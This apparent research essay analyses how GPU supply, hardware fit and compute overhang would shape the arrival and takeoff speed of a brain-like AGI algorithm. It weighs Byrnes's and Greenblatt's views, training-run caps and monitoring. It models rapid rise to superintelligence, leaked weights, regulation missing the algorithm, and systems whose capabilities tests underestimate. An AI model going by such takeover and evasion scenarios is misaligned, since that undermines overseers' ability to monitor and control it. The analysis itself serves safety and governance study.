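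That result assumes that a program can calculate directly with the compact form. A hundred billion bits across 10^14 synapses is one bit per thousand synapses, so the brain would be storing the same information many times over or using most of its synapses for something else. An engineer who understood the algorithm might remove the repetition, but one who copied the wiring without understanding it would probably need the 1,250 chips.

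The H100e count will become a less accurate measure of what a private-weight learner can use as newer hardware arrives. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100e but has only 5.7 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory. Epoch AI describes the conversion as approximate and most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed. For a learner limited by memory size or bandwidth, a fleet of Rubins would be equivalent to roughly a third to two thirds as many H100s as its H100e count implies.

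### No idle stock

Few GPUs are idle in 2026, although Byrnes wrote of chips "lying around". The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run language models grows 3.4-fold a year, while several imperfect measures of demand grow about tenfold. TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion this year to expand its factories, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC's customers still want more.

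A new algorithm would therefore have to displace other work, which is easier for a company that already rents the chips than for an outsider. OpenAI reportedly rents its chips mostly through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It can presumably change what runs on them without asking anyone, though it would lose revenue or delay research by doing so. An outsider can't get those chips until a contract ends or the company renting them agrees to give them up.

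Money can speed this up considerably. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly set to spend $6 billion in the second. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion. Part of the increase came from an agreement to rent data centers from a competitor, xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. The agreement covers all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. If a company will rent an entire data center to a rival at the right price, reluctant owners are unlikely to hold back an algorithm with obvious commercial value for long.

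Companies would be harder to persuade before the algorithm's value is obvious. Google gives about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business and divides the rest between Google DeepMind and uses such as recommendations. Third-party estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips about evenly between recommendations and leading AI models. Both companies earn money from these systems today, so an algorithm with promising results but no customers would probably start with a research budget.

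### How fast reinforcement learning spread

The spread of reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 shows how quickly companies can redirect computing power once they know a method works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that turning its base model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, less than 6 percent of the chip time it had used for pretraining. In April, OpenAI said it had increased training compute another tenfold for o3, the successor to o1. In July, xAI announced that it had used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to train Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining.

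If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning, that stage would have taken about 170 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization, or 36 days on the whole cluster. That is more than a thousand times the chip time used for R1, which DeepSeek had released six months earlier. Within ten months of the first public reasoning model, at least one company was using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

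Ten months is probably optimistic for a challenger. OpenAI had worked on its method before September 2024, so the full time from first results was longer. Reinforcement learning also kept the transformer and most of its kernels, and its penalty on GPUs was modest. A brain-like algorithm would need new kernels for nearly everything. AI could write many of them, though its success on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip was with language models.

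The code would also have to run on several kinds of chip. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Google's share is growing quickly. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments to 2 million H100e within one quarter of 2026. Anthropic already rents chips from all three designers, so an algorithm that ran only on Nvidia's could use just part of Anthropic's fleet.

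### Large runs and the order of experience

Copies of a finished system don't need to be near each other, so if each fits on one chip, a developer can run them in any data center with spare capacity. Training a single system on many chips requires fast links between them, which limits a run to one site or a few well-connected ones. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site doubles every seven months. It lists the equivalent of 80,000 H100 GPUs in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. In spring 2026, xAI was aiming for the equivalent of about 1.4 million at Colossus 2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that by 2030 the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

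But more chips may not shorten the training of a brain-like system. A run of 10^23 FLOP with a P of 100 takes about 7 million H100-hours. A site with 300,000 H100e could finish it in 23 hours if the work divided perfectly. To get through a billion seconds of experience in that time, the system would have to run at 12,000 times real time. If it updated every 10 milliseconds of brain time, each update would have to finish in less than a microsecond, but a GPU takes several microseconds just to start an operation.

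If each update took 50 microseconds, the learner could run at 200 times real time and would need 58 days to get through about 32 years of experience. That experience would have to come from recordings or simulations, because a robot can't move 200 times faster than usual. Extra chips could shorten the run only if the algorithm allowed identical copies to learn in parallel and merge what they learned. An owner could also use extra chips to train many different versions at once and keep the best.

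### What a small group could rent and a large owner could redirect

The next table compares developers of different sizes. The first two rent H100s at $2 an hour for a year. The figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are from the end of 2025. The ranges again assume the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Developer | H100e | Brain-equivalents at a P of 10 | Brain-equivalents at a P of 100 | Separate learners that fit at one byte per synapse |
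|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with $50 million | 2,850 | 110 to 1,100 | 11 to 110 | 2 |
| Laboratory with $1 billion | 57,000 | 2,300 to 23,000 | 230 to 2,300 | 45 |
| Anthropic | At least 1 million | 40,000 to 400,000 | 4,000 to 40,000 | 800 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 68,000 to 680,000 | 6,800 to 68,000 | 1,400 |
| Google, including chips it rents out | 5 million | 200,000 to 2 million | 20,000 to 200,000 | 4,000 |

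The group with $50 million could complete a training run of 10^23 FLOP in about 100 days, even with a P of 100. It could then run a few dozen copies of the system, enough to prove that the algorithm worked and perhaps to earn some money. Growing to a hundred thousand copies would take years of revenue, a very large investment or a deal with a company that already has the chips.

OpenAI could give the algorithm 60 times as many chips as the small group has by redirecting a tenth of the chips it had at the end of 2025. That tenth has probably grown severalfold since. Outside forecasters predicted in spring 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which Epoch AI interprets as roughly fourfold growth in computing power. If OpenAI's computing power grew that much and all of it went to the algorithm, OpenAI could run 27,000 to 270,000 brain-equivalents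 with a P of 100, but it would have to give up its existing business.

In Byrnes's most favorable case, the learner would take up 12.5 GB, which would fit in the 24 GB of memory on a gaming GPU such as the RTX 4090. The GPU could read all the weights about 80 times a second. If that were enough to run the system at human speed, anyone with a good gaming PC could run a copy without renting a data-center chip.

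## Whether hardware lock-in delays a better algorithm or makes its arrival more abrupt

Lock-in gives people more time before a brain-like algorithm arrives, but the stock of chips that could run it grows each year. More copies could therefore start work at once when it arrives, which may leave people less time to respond. The utilization penalty, P, reduces this effect by limiting what each chip can do.

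### Three years of delay

If lock-in delays discovery by d years and the fleet grows by a factor of f each year, the fleet at discovery is f^d times as large as it would have been without the delay. AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports a common view that AI will take up most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity by 2030, after which growth has to slow, so the table also includes an assumed annual growth factor of 1.5. The table starts from a fleet of 40 million H100e and uses 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain's computation.

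| | Found today | Found in three years, f = 1.5 | Found in three years, f = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet (H100e) | 40 million | 135 million | 700 million |
| Brain-equivalents at a P of 10 | 1.6 to 16 million | 5.4 to 54 million | 28 to 280 million |
| Brain-equivalents at a P of 100 | 160,000 to 1.6 million | 540,000 to 5.4 million | 2.8 to 28 million |

An algorithm that fit GPUs well and arrived on time would find a smaller fleet but could use all of it. By comparison, the late and poorly fitting algorithm would have f^d / P times as much useful computing power. Lock-in therefore makes the initial jump larger only if

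d > ln P / ln f

At 2.6-fold growth a year, the delay has to exceed 2.4 years for a P of 10 and 4.8 years for a P of 100. At 1.5-fold growth, it has to exceed 5.7 and 11.4 years. With a P of 100, even at the faster growth rate, an algorithm that arrived three years late would have less than a fifth of the useful computing power that a well-fitting one would have had on time.

### A second jump

The penalty might not last. Better kernels could soon speed up the algorithm, perhaps 20-fold over a hasty first version by Byrnes's guess. Custom chips could remove the rest of the penalty two to four years after someone specified them, but existing GPUs would still have it. The table shows how much the whole fleet's useful computing power would grow in one year if a tenth of that year's new capacity were custom chips that run the algorithm as well as GPUs run language models.

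| Fleet growth | P of 10 | P of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 2.6-fold | 4.0-fold | 18-fold |

With a P of 10, this second jump would hardly stand out from the fleet's ordinary growth. With a P of 100, it would be very large but not a surprise, since people would already know about the algorithm. If the system had become superintelligent in the meantime, the custom chips would multiply the number of superintelligent copies.

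### Byrnes's case for an abrupt arrival

Some people want AGI to arrive early, so that less computing power is available when it does. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason to expect that AGI arriving soon would mean a slower takeoff, or rise to superintelligence. Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that it has long been too late for this. He is right if the algorithm needs little compute to run. If the brain does 10^12 FLOP/s and there is no penalty, today's fleet could already run 16 billion copies, and more chips would change little. But at 10^15 FLOP/s and a penalty P of 100, it could run only 160,000, so an 18-fold increase would matter a lot.

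In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first striking results to superintelligence. He attributes an estimate of millions of person-years to AI 2027, a well-known scenario based on language models. Because a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, he thinks anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would also stop it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do that work, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that pool what they learn.

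He challenges people who expect a gradual rise to name a bottleneck that would let the system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one, so he expects the rise to take between zero and two years, and he wouldn't rule out a single training run that crossed both thresholds in the same week. A group that was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would add months at best.

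Byrnes expects researchers to train such a system on something like ten H100s, which would be cheap and almost impossible to track. In two weeks at 40 percent utilization, ten H100s perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but a P of 100 cuts this to 5 × 10^19. That would cover a human upbringing only if the brain did no more than 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s, half the lowest figure implied by Byrnes's estimates. At a P of 10, the brain could do up to 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is within his range. His scenario therefore requires either an algorithm that fits the hardware well or a brain that needs very little compute.

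### Greenblatt's reply

In a comment under Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that he expects a weaker version of the algorithm to come first and to be practical only on a very large cluster. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with far more chips would train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. He answers Byrnes's challenge by arguing that researchers would need time to get from an algorithm that uses 1,000 times the brain's computation to one that uses no more than the brain does.

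Poor hardware fit affects who could train these weaker versions. The next table assumes that an upbringing takes 10^23 FLOP and that the work divides perfectly among the chips. The laboratory spends $1 billion a year on 57,000 H100s, and the large site has the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, which is what xAI planned for Colossus 2.

| Computation needed, relative to the brain | Laboratory, P of 1 | Laboratory, P of 100 | Large site, P of 100 |
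|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 51 days | 14 years | 7 months |
| 100 times | 5 days | 17 months | 3 weeks |
| 10 times | 12 hours | 51 days | 2 days |
| Equal | 1 hour | 5 days | 5 hours |

If the algorithm fit GPUs well, the laboratory could train even the weakest version, and other people might see a series of improving systems. With a P of 100, the laboratory could not complete a run in reasonable time until the algorithm was within about 10 times the brain's efficiency, so its first working system would be nearly finished. Poor fit can therefore keep other people from seeing the weak versions that would have served as a warning, unless a company with a very large site takes an interest early.

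Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well, but he thinks it will impress people only when it is almost complete. Another commenter doubts this because evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain combines 20 innovations, a system with only some of them might already be a costly or unskilled AGI, and finding the others could take years. A third commenter compares building such a system to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine from cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

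Greenblatt also argues that developers would combine the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual. People learn partly by imitation, and he thinks a brain-like learner would probably do even better with 10^26 FLOP of training on the best human data. Byrnes thinks this kind of imitation would hinder the learner, because a language model learns to repeat statements that make no sense to it, while a person asks what they mean. He also thinks AI companies already know about the parts of the brain that would be easy to add to a language model.

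Greenblatt estimates from AlphaGo Zero's training record that going from the level of a skilled human Go player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects other abilities to improve more slowly, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much. A team that had worked with 1,000 H100s could cover a 300-fold gap by moving to a single site with 300,000, but a 40,000-fold gap would take the entire fleet. An overhang therefore makes a sudden rise much more plausible if returns to computation are as high as they were in Go.

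Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100 equivalents would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of any better-equipped group. He gave a higher chance, about 10 percent, to a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the history of language models supports his view, though he doesn't consider it strong evidence. If the core algorithm has improved only about tenfold since 2018, as he estimates, researchers got close to the best version quickly. He expects a brain-like algorithm to improve even faster because it would need so little computation that researchers could test changes rapidly. But a large P would remove much of that benefit.

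### Who would have the chips

The companies with the most chips might adopt the new method before a startup using it could overtake them. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the current leaders are at least as likely to incorporate a startup's new idea as the startup is to pass them. Scott Alexander expects the same companies to provide chips quickly. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he notes that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up, which they have now done. He nevertheless expects a new paradigm to start where language models stop and to progress at the same rate.

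Alexander's point about scaling suggests that a sudden rise is more likely than his forecast implies. A company that could give a new method a thousand times more computation within weeks would complete in that time a scale-up that took transformers several years. Progress would stay gradual only if the company had already been using the method, for example as a small part of its language models, and had expanded that part as the method improved.

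Delay is the larger effect if the algorithm needs a lot of computation. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s and P is 100, today's fleet could run 1,600 copies. Three more years of growth at 2.6-fold per year would raise that to 28,000, still too few to change the world suddenly, and further growth would depend on new chips. The overhang is the larger effect if the algorithm needs little computation and stays obscure until it works, and if its inventors own many chips or can get them quickly. If AI systems at Anthropic or OpenAI found the algorithm, the wait for chips would be short, but at least that company would have had a chance to notice weak versions beforehand.

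### Overhangs in other technologies

Sudden jumps of this kind seem to be rare. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology, an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up rapidly. The search found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Jet engines improved greatly in the meantime, but nobody set a record with one until 1963. The record then rose very fast for two years, almost reaching the earlier trend, and then stalled again. One important similarity to the challenger's situation is that aircraft makers paid for the jet engine, just as companies that sell language models pay for the GPUs that a new algorithm would use. But record-breaking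 cars had little economic value, so few people were trying to use the engines sooner.

AI Impacts set aside technologies that paused for technical reasons because its survey was about bans on AI research, but those cases are more relevant to an undiscovered algorithm. The capacity of optical fiber stopped growing for a while because the fourth generation needed three changes at once. When engineers had made all three, capacity rose quickly back to its earlier trend. Particle accelerators also had bursts of progress, each after a new design replaced one that had reached diminishing returns. Both cases support the idea that a difficult invention can lead to several years' worth of progress in a short time. Byrnes expects growth far beyond the old trend, which did not happen in either case.

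The survey suggests three reasons why overhangs are uncommon. Governments rarely lift bans completely, investors and students lose interest during a ban, and demand for the technology's inputs falls. The first reason does not apply to a method that nobody has banned, and the third does not apply because language models would sustain demand for chips. The second does apply, because researchers may leave a field that never produces results. In a comment on the survey, an AI Impacts reader added that AI's main bottleneck may be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause, while many other technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself.

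AI Impacts reports verifying only about five cases in which one advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, modern chess algorithms need 100 times less computation than older ones, a gain equal to about ten years of progress. That gain could have come from many small improvements, so it doesn't show that a single discovery would have the same effect.

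Language models benefited from an overhang of existing hardware and data. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and large amounts of digital text were available. Similarly, the World Wide Web spread quickly in the 1990s because many people already had computers and modems. Existing equipment sped up both changes, but they still took years.

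A late arrival could be more abrupt than these examples suggest if the algorithm's compute advantage, A, grows with the fleet. If a challenger improved on language models as the transformer did on the LSTM, A would triple when its run became 18 times larger. Three years of 2.6-fold annual growth would therefore multiply the effect of its computing power by about 53, instead of 18 if A stayed constant. At 1.5-fold growth, the figure would be 5.4 instead of 3.4. But the same growth would make the algorithm easier to notice in experiments, so a very long delay would be less likely.

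### What limits on training runs would catch

Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The agreement's drafters assumed that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after six years a run under the cap could produce a model that would take 7 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, more than Grok 4 used. The drafters therefore concluded that governments would also have to ban research into better algorithms, which they recognized would be controversial.

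The cap would stay effective for longer if most algorithmic progress depends on increasingly large training runs. Forethought cites a calculation by Gundlach's team that algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the scale of the largest runs, but only 155 times as efficient at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, the necessary computation halves every 13 months. If that rate also applied just below the cap, six years of progress would make it possible to train, within the cap, a model that takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP today. Gundlach and colleagues also expect limits on computing power to slow algorithmic progress.

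A brain-like algorithm could fall under such a cap without further progress. But if it fit GPUs poorly, it would use far more chip time than a well-suited algorithm with the same FLOP count. The table assumes a P of 100.

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in a billion seconds | H100-hours needed | Language-model run that takes as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^21 | 69,000 | 10^23 FLOP |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 6.9 million | 10^25 FLOP |
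| 10^15 | 10^24 | 69 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 6.9 billion | 10^28 FLOP |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit the first three runs, though the third would barely fit. A language model reaches that cap after about 690,000 H100-hours, and limiting chip time to that amount would stop every run except the first. Inspectors who recorded how many chips a project used, and for how long, would therefore be more likely to notice a brain-like learner than inspectors who counted only useful FLOP. They would lose this advantage once better software or custom chips reduced the penalty.

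Byrnes expects such rules to miss the algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that knowing where the large data centers are and what code they run would help governments only slightly. He thinks no government could realistically regulate researchers who test small models and publish the results. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who present their own alternatives as safer. In his earlier post, he argues that even if training did require a large data center, the finished weights would eventually leak, and many people could afford to train the system further.

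The opposite case is strongest if Greenblatt is right that early versions need very large clusters. Governments that monitored those clusters could then see the new method before it could run on smaller ones. A cap would also slow the experiments in which a scale-dependent algorithm first shows its advantage. It would help least against a method that already worked well in small runs, and it might encourage people to look for one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger systems. If companies had to keep their systems small, researchers might find more methods that work at small scale.

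Limiting training runs affects the overhang differently from limiting chips. If governments capped runs for three years but companies kept buying chips at the current rate, the fleet would be 18 times as large when the cap ended. If governments also stopped the fleet from growing, no more overhang would build up. AI 2040, another proposal that Forethought discusses, would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements more obvious. The proposal would also leave far more computing power available for any algorithm that researchers still found.

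Racing ahead with language models would not reliably use up the overhang either. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, responds to the hope that change will stay gradual as long as the smartest AI systems need most of the world's computing hardware by arguing that intelligence probably has thresholds. Humans evolved gradually from apelike ancestors, but only humans went on to build a technological civilization. Success with language models also pays for more chips, which a more efficient algorithm could later use.

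### Time to prepare

A delay before discovery helps safety only if people can prepare for an algorithm they haven't seen. Byrnes thinks they can, at least partly, because they can study the brain now. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that researchers need to work out how to give such a system safe goals, and how to test it in isolation, while it still seems irrelevant. In mid-2025 he guessed that the new paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away. If lock-in added three years to that, safety researchers would have three more years to prepare, but by his estimate there would still be at most two years between the first clear warning and superintelligence.

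The penalty could lengthen that warning period for a small team. Five full training runs of two weeks each, one after another, would take ten weeks. With the same chips and a P of 30, they would take almost six years. A large company could avoid most of this wait by using 30 times as many chips, if the algorithm could run in parallel. The length of the warning period may therefore depend more on how many chips the developer has than on when the algorithm is discovered.

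Greenblatt's scenario gives developers more time to learn from experience. They could study weaker systems for a year or more and use language models and early versions of the new method to help with safety research. Byrnes welcomes help from language models but doubts that systems based on the new algorithm would help in time. He thinks that by the time they were good enough to contribute, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence than to make it safe. He also expects ordinary tests of their abilities to be unreliable, because a system that keeps learning may fail a test and later work out how to do the task.
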